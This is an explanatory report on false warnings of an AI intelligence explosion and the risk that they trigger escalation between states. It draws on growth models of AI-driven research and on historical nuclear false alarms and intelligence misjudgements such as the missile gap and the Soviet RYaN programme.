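# False warnings of an intelligence explosion and the risk that they trigger escalation

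## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would a false warning of one be?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, so that advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This was a thought experiment for decades, but companies and governments have now started to watch for an intelligence explosion because AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them and do a growing part of the research.

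The signs that an intelligence explosion is starting are ambiguous. A government could mistake an ordinary burst of progress for the start of one and react, perhaps by attacking the rival it thinks is about to pull ahead. It could also dismiss a real explosion as hype.

### Competing definitions

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion as a dramatic speed-up in AI progress, driven by AI itself, that packs years' worth of advances "into months or less". It is the most prominent recent treatment of the subject, and its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

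Others use the term differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. No physical system can meet that condition, so every warning would be false by this standard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is about a broader change, in which decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development happen within years or months. A speed-up that stayed inside the AI companies would satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition without producing this broader change.

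The related term "recursive self-improvement" is more ambiguous. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, says that competing definitions have caused a lot of confusion. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement, others only to growth faster than exponential or to a process that runs without humans. This confusion could lead to a false warning. An engineer could truthfully report that recursive self-improvement has begun, meaning only that AI helps to build AI, and a minister could think that AI development now runs without humans.

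Chan and colleagues' definition is best for studying warnings because it concerns the speed of AI progress, which someone could at least try to measure.

### How the software loop would work

AI could speed up its own development through better chips or better software. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because AI systems are improving quickly at software research, and because a software gain can be applied to further AI development almost at once, whereas new hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

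The loop begins when AI systems take over research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, and so add to the effective research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 of them on a task that would fill a researcher's working day. That is equivalent to adding 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI with expert-level research skills would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

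That workforce then improves the software. Some improvements reduce the compute needed to run a model, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make training more efficient, so the next model is more capable. Either way, the effective workforce grows again without new chips, and the larger workforce looks for further improvements. Older technologies also had feedback loops (better chips run better chip-design tools), but humans did most of the work between improvements. As AI takes over more of that work, each software gain speeds up a larger share of the process.

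Four things work against this. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and adding researchers does not by itself increase the supply of either. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Some processes also take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more.

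### The number that decides whether the loop speeds up

Economists have studied diminishing returns, the first of these frictions, most closely. They summarize it with a parameter called r, the returns to research effort. If researchers double their input, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r, so it doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2.

Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as

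dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, they assume that E rises in proportion to A, because better software means more researchers or better ones. Substituting for E makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate climbs as software improves only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1. When r equals 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. When r is below 1, progress fades, even though machines are doing all the research.

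The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used historical data on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, the ranges they give a 90% probability of containing the true value, are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

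Chan and colleagues use the central values to estimate how quickly progress would speed up after AI research is fully automated, which has not happened yet. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress is ten times faster after eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency, all nine take about 17 months. By then, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today.

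The 17-month figure is not very reliable. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers as a stand-in for research effort, which leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years in which computing power grew enormously, so the estimates may count gains that more chips made possible as software gains. Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. For instance, most estimates of r leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

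The largest doubt concerns computing power for experiments. If the stock of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers explodes, each researcher has less computing power to work with. In a simple version of the model where computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input, Ho and Whitfill find that r falls by a factor of three, which puts all their estimates below 1. With that correction, the calculation above gives the opposite result, and each doubling takes nearly 50% longer than the last. The same historical data therefore imply either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how far experiments need more chips, and nobody has good evidence on that.

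Some researchers are more confident. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Full automation does not guarantee an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues look for a different threshold, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues treat this as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It isn't sufficient, because a self-sustaining acceleration could still be slow or stop after a few months.

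Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close the threshold is. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They estimate that the loop sustains itself once each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those points comes to 9% a point.

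The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would widen the gap. But 9% is an average, and the return per point seems to be rising, so the newest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests. Chan and colleagues interpret the same work to mean that the threshold has not been reached but that newer systems are probably approaching it. On this evidence, AI was already speeding up AI research in 2026, but the loop was not yet self-sustaining. This makes it hard for those responsible for raising an alarm to decide whether to do so.

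### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any warning system can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | An explosion is under way | No explosion is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **A warning sounds** | Hit | False positive (false alarm) |
| **No warning sounds** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A warning given during a real explosion also counts as a miss if the people who receive it dismiss it, since the result is the same as if there had been no warning. An organisation that raises the alarm on weaker evidence will miss fewer real explosions but issue more false warnings.

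False alarms about an intelligence explosion can arise in three quite different ways.

A warning can be false because a measurement shows AI progress accelerating when it has not. AI capability is hard to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that it can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are imprecise and often inaccurate.

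**Progress has accelerated for another reason.** A company may have bought more chips, hired more people or found a new method. Ho and Whitfill suggest that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up software progress in this way. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, that compares how strongly AI gains feed into further research with how quickly the research gets harder. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. More money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing that number, and he concludes that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. The difference matters to a rival because a speed-up that comes from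 spending lasts as long as the spending does, and others can try to match it.

**AI is speeding up research, but the loop does not sustain itself.** This is the hardest kind of false warning to recognise, because most of the signs an observer would look for are real. AI does much of the work, researchers get more done and models improve faster, but the feedback is too weak to keep the acceleration going. The change can still be large. In one of Burtsev's scenarios the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet AI's help brings human-level AI forward by almost 3 years and superintelligence by about 22, compared with a world in which AI gives no help. He chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures are not a forecast.

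Burtsev's model also shows how people could miss an intelligence explosion. When the reproduction number first passes 1, amplification starts from nearly nothing, and for a while the process looks like ordinary acceleration. The loop could already be amplifying while someone waits for an unmistakable jump in capability.

### An event without an agreed starting point

This sorting assumes that someone could tell, at least afterwards, whether an explosion was under way. Chan and colleagues concede in a note to their paper that defining an explosion precisely enough to measure it is "tricky", and they leave that to future work. They want companies to report indicators that would help governments detect the onset of an explosion, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of improvement in algorithms, but they do not specify what level of these indicators would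 mean that one has begun.

One borderline case is a temporary spurt in AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues think "growth spurts" are likely because they expect AI to be better at some parts of model development than at others. Suppose AI becomes very good at tuning the low-level code that runs on chips, but this code already achieves half of its possible efficiency, so tuning can at most double it. Progress may speed up, and even meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a time, until the slower parts of the process hold it back. A warning issued during the spurt would be correct at the time, but would look mistaken a few months later.

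AI might also improve itself rapidly only at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, while its usefulness in the wider economy grew at the old rate. An economist looking for explosive growth would call a warning of an intelligence explosion a false alarm in that case, but a defence ministry might not, because the AI could also become superhuman at breaking into computer networks.

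METR's researchers list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they find none of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Who would hear the warning, and what they might do

The company would probably know first, because it uses its newest systems internally before releasing them and keeps much of the relevant data private. Its government might hear next, from the company, auditors or a whistleblower. A rival state would have to rely on published figures, espionage or the press.

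News coverage can make a warning sound more certain than it was. Chan and colleagues wrote that automating AI research *could* trigger an intelligence explosion. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a news report for Axios, Olson (2026) wrote that, according to the authors, self-improving models "will create" one, and added only further down that they consider it far from certain. A foreign ministry that read only the opening paragraphs would have thought the researchers were making a stronger claim than they were.

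A mild form of escalation is for a government to start a crash AI programme of its own. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. More serious forms include cyberattacks on a rival's AI projects, strikes on its data centres, and preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would lightly attack another nuclear power over computer research, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, and a false warning could create that impression.

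GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, adds that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A false warning can create that prospect even when there is no such lead.

Few works directly address what would happen then. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* comes close by discussing the expectation that states will sabotage a rival they detect making significant progress towards superintelligence. Other relevant work is scattered across fields: economists study whether the loop can sustain itself, strategists study deterrence between AI powers, and historians have studied how governments misjudged each other's secret weapons programmes. The most extensive record of false alarms concerns nuclear attack, where officers sometimes had only minutes to decide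 whether to believe their instruments.

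## How have warnings of nuclear attack gone wrong?

Since the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have run networks of satellites, radars and computers to detect a missile attack before the first warhead lands. These networks have repeatedly given false alarms, and four of the best known came in November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. No one fired a nuclear weapon in response to any of them, and people still disagree about how much of that was due to good design and how much to luck.

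An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine can take much less. In a memoir reprinted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), former White House aide Robert Gates wrote that an American president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

### The two-sensor rule

The main safeguard is dual phenomenology, the rule that two types of sensor based on different physical principles must confirm an attack warning. In the American system, satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground then track the missile as a solid object. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false detection by the satellite but not by the radar. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called the arrangement a "fundamental and critical design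 feature".

Satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but the second reading, from radar, takes several minutes more, especially for intercontinental missiles. An officer who waits for it leaves less time for a decision.

The rule also leaves a gap, because a fault in the computers or communication lines that carry sensor data to a command post can make the screen show an attack that no satellite or radar has detected. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, received the data from all the sensors and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers. Those posts also received data directly from the satellites and from some of the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare NORAD's analysis with part of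 the original data. This comparison proved important in 1979 and 1980.

### Training data on a live screen, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles on their way to North America, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the display had the pattern of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at several command posts at once.

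The attack was a software simulation that staff were running to test NORAD's computers, and it somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. His command had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for it.

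Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979 to President Jimmy Carter in a memo, now in a declassified White House file, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within sixty seconds, he wrote, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that did not fit a real attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had found nothing either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. Senior officers on a conference call ruled the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

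Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the event, though he also had a reason to make the system look sound.

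The alarm did some diplomatic damage even after everyone knew it was false. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a senior State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting.

### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

Seven months later the network failed in a different place. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

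In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) pieces together the night of 3 June from official accounts that partly contradict each other. At 2:25 a.m. the screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's duty controller waited about two minutes, then ordered the bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD said no sensor had detected anything. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. At 2:31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental ones that had supposedly already landed.

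Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts had different numbers on their screens. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40, but at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders and sets off protective measures. As one of these measures, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed up for several hours. The senators accepted that the officer had called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous and sees no reasonable explanation for why the officers did not end the episode much earlier.

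On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to track down the fault, and the false warning appeared again. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft, although everyone now knew the system was producing errors. SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended.

Dual phenomenology worked in June 1980. The satellites and radars showed no attack, which convinced the officers that the warning was false. It took them longer because NORAD could not see the messages it was sending, so its staff were answering questions about an attack that did not appear on their own screens. NORAD then installed a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line check. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct feed before alerting the crews.

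The chip was the most likely cause, but this was never confirmed. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Podvig points out that stray twos don't explain a reading of 9,000 missiles that appeared for a few seconds at the reserve centre on 28 May.

Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start one of their own. An official would not rule out such a chain reaction and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

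In the most famous story from these years, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates dated the call to November 1979. Kimball puts it in June 1980, and so does *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study of near nuclear use for the London institute Chatham House. June seems more likely. That alarm began at 2:25 a.m., and a fault that inserted twos would help explain why, in the Chatham House version, the count Brzezinski heard rose from 220 to 2,200.

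### Sunlight and clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. It was a tense period. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*), and Soviet intelligence was searching for signs of a planned Western first strike.

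Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false. According to Lewis and colleagues, he did so partly because five missiles were far too few for the first strike that Soviet strategists expected, and partly because the system could not identify the missiles' trails. Petrov, who was covering another officer's shift that night, also knew the system's weaknesses unusually well. The satellites had entered service in late 1982 before they were fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning their software.

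The satellites had registered sunlight and clouds as burning rocket motors. Only one type of sensor had raised the alarm. Physics Today notes that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. But Petrov had to make his decision 15 to 20 minutes before the radar confirmed it.

Petrov was one of several obstacles to nuclear war, though some retellings make him the only one. The computer passed such alarms up the chain automatically, and officers at three or more higher levels would have assessed this one. Soviet plans also called for waiting to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. The General Staff's most drastic response to the satellite warning would have been a preliminary order that made retaliation possible. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* wrongly says that Soviet protocol required a retaliatory attack and that Petrov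 kept the launches from his superiors. Petrov still deserves the credit he gets, because nobody can know what his superiors would have done had he told them the attack was real.

### A rocket that really existed, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a large rocket rise off the coast of Norway. It was a research rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the crews.

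A single rocket alarmed Russian officers, though it might seem harmless by Petrov's reasoning. They had in mind an attack in which one missile from an American submarine explodes high above Russia and blinds its radars before the main strike. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear command system in response. After tracking the rocket for some minutes, the crews could see that it was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. It is unclear how close Russia came to doing anything more, since much of the story rests on Yeltsin's own account.

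Dual phenomenology offers little protection in a case like this. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, and a satellite with a view of the launch would have confirmed it. The Russians misidentified the rocket, and the information they lacked was in a letter from Norway. People could similarly measure an acceleration in AI progress accurately but explain it wrongly.

### How often did the alarm sound?

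American command posts handled a possible warning in three steps, each involving more senior people. Duty officers first held a missile display conference to look at the data. A threat assessment conference came next, followed by a missile attack conference with the president. Hart and Goldwater published the official counts of these conferences.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
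| Missile display conferences, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Most of these conferences were routine and followed real physical events that the sensors had picked up, or changes to the sensors themselves. Possible threats to North America came up about twice a week, and only about one conference in a thousand went on to the second step. The count leaves out computer faults, which NORAD thought happened two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

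Besides the alarms of 9 November and 3 June, two events led to threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, received a call at four in the morning and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the possible path of one reached the United States. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth conference on 6 June, but Podvig thinks this is an error.

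### Did the safeguards work?

The officials responsible thought the warning system had worked. According to Brzezinski's summary, Brown concluded that the system had been "vindicated" in 1979 because people had contained and corrected the errors. Hart and Goldwater wrote of June 1980 that "the total system worked properly", since people had caught the electronics' mistakes. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines to save the aircraft in case the attack was real. Senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before a nuclear strike.

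The best-known critic of this view is Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, who studied the alarms in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed from cases such as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. It applies to systems that are both complex, so that their parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable. Adding safeguards may not help, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. In the chip failure, for example, the false warning came from a line check that NORAD ran to make the network more reliable.

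Sagan also argued that the same faults could have had much worse results at another time, such as during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Soviets had launched missiles in an exercise on 15 March, eleven weeks before the chip failed. If it had failed during that exercise, the satellites would have been detecting real launches while SAC's screen showed 200 missiles.

His other complaint was that defence officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals and so avoided learning about the system as a whole. This seems only partly fair. Brown assured Carter in November 1979 that an incident of that kind could not recur, and NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million. After June 1980 he warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might well cause another false alert. He was right, and GAO reported in 1985 that the false events had not stopped. But Brown still insisted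 that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable action, which is a stronger claim than the record supports.

The value of the human check depends on what the military plans to do with a warning. In the late 1970s the United States added to its war plan an option to launch its land-based missiles while an attack was still under way. Odom objected in a 1979 memo, published by the National Security Archive (2019), that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for that. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, thought the option weakened the older safeguard of waiting until an attack was certain.

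Podvig doubts that having a human in the loop guarantees much. In June 1980, satellite and radar data showed no attack, but the officers still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. Their checklists were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, and had no option for saying that the machine was behaving oddly and should be ignored.

Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error, dismissing a real attack as a false alarm. They asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come before it. Officers who have seen many false readings learn to discount them. On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and no command post called a conference. The command posts were right to ignore the reading, but a habit of ignoring such readings is dangerous if an enemy knows about it.

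### Learning only from crises that ended well

Any judgement on this dispute has to rely on cases that all ended without nuclear war. If each serious alarm has the same probability p of ending in nuclear use, the chance of surviving n alarms is (1 − p)^n. For the four alarms described here, that chance is still 5% when p is 53%, so four good outcomes cannot rule out a risk of about one half per alarm. Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents of near nuclear use, including wartime crises, and the same calculation with 13 cases allows a p of up to 21%. With all 3,850 display conferences from 1979 and early 1980, the limit falls below 0.1%. The safeguards therefore look excellent if every conference counts as a test, but barely tested if only the serious alarms count. Most of the conferences concerned things that nobody mistook for an attack.

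The sample is also skewed because if one of these alarms had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Survivors will therefore find that no alarm led to such a war, whether their systems are safe or they have been lucky. Governments also keep embarrassing incidents secret. *Too Close for Comfort*, an article by Aghlani, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, says there have probably been other close calls that the public doesn't know about. More hidden cases would mean that alarms are more frequent than they seem, but also that people have handled more of them safely.

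The alarms differed in how far they got and what stopped them. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 failed the first check against independent sensor data, and several levels of decision remained above that check. In 1983 a Soviet officer had to judge the alarm before such data existed. In 1995 the warning reached the Russian president. Lewis and colleagues conclude from a wider set of cases that individuals have repeatedly prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol, and that the world has been lucky. That fits 1983 better than 1979 or 1980, when the procedures themselves led officers to check the sensors. On the whole, Sagan was right that false warnings would keep coming, and the officials were right that their checks could catch them in peacetime. Nobody knows how those checks would perform in a crisis, when officers already expected an attack.

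The nuclear alarms also had the advantage of ending by themselves, because within about half an hour the missiles would either have landed or not. A warning of an intelligence explosion has no such deadline, so the doubt could last for months.

### China's early-warning system

China is now building a posture like the one that produced the American alarms. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military assessed that China uses infrared satellites and large radars to detect incoming missiles so it can strike back before they explode. Richter and Tom argue in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China has the equipment to confirm an attack with two independent types of sensor, known as dual phenomenology, but probably does not require this confirmation.

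Chinese military researchers want to merge data from different sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. This can reduce noise and save time, but it can also make it hard for an officer to tell whether a satellite and a radar each detected a missile or only one of them did. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised that the warnings were false because they could check separate sources.

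Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, sees a related danger in any early-warning system that relies on neural networks. Operators may lack the time or information to challenge the system's conclusion, and there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train it on. She also thinks AI could reduce the risk if faster analysis gave leaders more time to decide.

Chinese strategists also seem to value speed more than American ones do. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their writers, unlike US military analysts, worried mainly about missing an attack. More recently, a research director in China's missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

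The case is far from conclusive, because Richter and Tom rely on published articles, and a government could easily have a two-sensor rule without discussing it in journals. Richter and Tom concede that it is difficult to judge with high confidence what China requires before a launch. Chinese experts also know about past false alarms. In 2021 a writer in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, used those of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation.

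## How have governments misjudged what a rival was secretly building or planning?

An intelligence explosion would unfold over months, mostly inside a rival's offices and data centres. A government watching for one would face much the same problem as one tracking a secret weapons programme, and governments have both underestimated and overestimated such programmes. The United States failed to foresee the first Soviet atomic bomb, and later expected hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. It overlooked most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991, then invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

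### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could test an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and would most probably do so in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one that August. An American weather plane collected radioactive dust from the explosion on 3 September, but few people in the government knew of it. On 20 September the CIA issued a report repeating the old dates. American analysts had underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could find, and they did not yet know how much Soviet spies had taken from the American bomb project.

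The next big error went in the other direction. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many of these missiles the Soviets would deploy. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, later collected the forecasts in an internal account, *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

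| Estimate issued | Soviet intercontinental force | Date it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | September 1961 |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. A later estimate, published by the State Department, gave 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964, so the force analysts had expected in 1961 arrived about three years late.

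The analysts had good evidence about missile tests because the United States could monitor the Soviet test range, but they had very little about how many missiles the Soviets were building or where they were putting them. Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the national estimates, wrote in a February 1961 draft briefing that his analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too serious for them to refuse.

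They also decided that a lack of firm evidence of missile bases did not mean there were no bases. This was reasonable, because searches in the late 1950s had little chance of finding a real deployment. If a search would find one with probability c, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − c, so a search with a 10% chance of success lowers the odds by only a tenth. The analysts' mistake was to rely instead on what the Soviets were able to build and how much they would gain from building it, which led them to forecast a large, steady build-up. The agencies later concluded that the Soviets had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and to wait for a better design.

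The CIA consulted 40 outside missile experts in 1958 and 1959, but this did not help because they had no better evidence of deployment than the analysts did. British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, were more accurate about intercontinental missiles but later did poorly on medium-range ones. The U.S. Air Force, which operated the country's bombers and land-based intercontinental missiles, often argued for higher estimates, and the Army for lower ones. In April 1960 a working group under an Army chairman reported that the Soviets had only one operational site, the test range, but the official forecast had barely changed by the presidential election that November.

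John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and won narrowly. According to Military Wiki, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined satellite photographs in January 1961 and found no launchers, and in February he said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort. Kennedy still asked Congress in March for more missile submarines and double the production capacity for land-based Minuteman missiles. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* recounts that further aerial and satellite photography eventually gave the agency a more accurate count.

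The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Both missile programmes predated the scare, so it is hard to say how much of the build-up the scare caused. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War. Many historians think the resulting American lead was one reason the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962.

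### RYaN and its list of signs

In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence tried to detect any decision by Western leaders to launch a surprise nuclear attack. Such a decision is harder to see than a missile base, which a camera can find. The project was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and combined a list of signs for spies to watch for with a computer model.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) breaks general tasks, such as uncovering political decisions to attack, into signs an agent could see. In Washington these included a crowded White House car park, officials working on Sundays or leaving dinners early, and former presidents arriving in the city. Agents also had to watch for financial signs by following the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

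Many of these things would probably happen before a nuclear war, but they would also happen during a foreign crisis or a budget dispute. Former presidents also gather in Washington for state funerals. An indicator is useful only if it is much more common before an attack than at other times, but many entries in the catalogue mention "frequent" visits or a "large number" of cars without giving a figure.

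Military exercises were a particular problem because they could count either as an innocent explanation or as a sign of attack. One entry covers unusual activity among NATO staffs only if no large exercise explains it, while another lists troops held at higher readiness "under the pretext" of an exercise. The Soviets had good reason to worry about such a pretext, since they had used exercises as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

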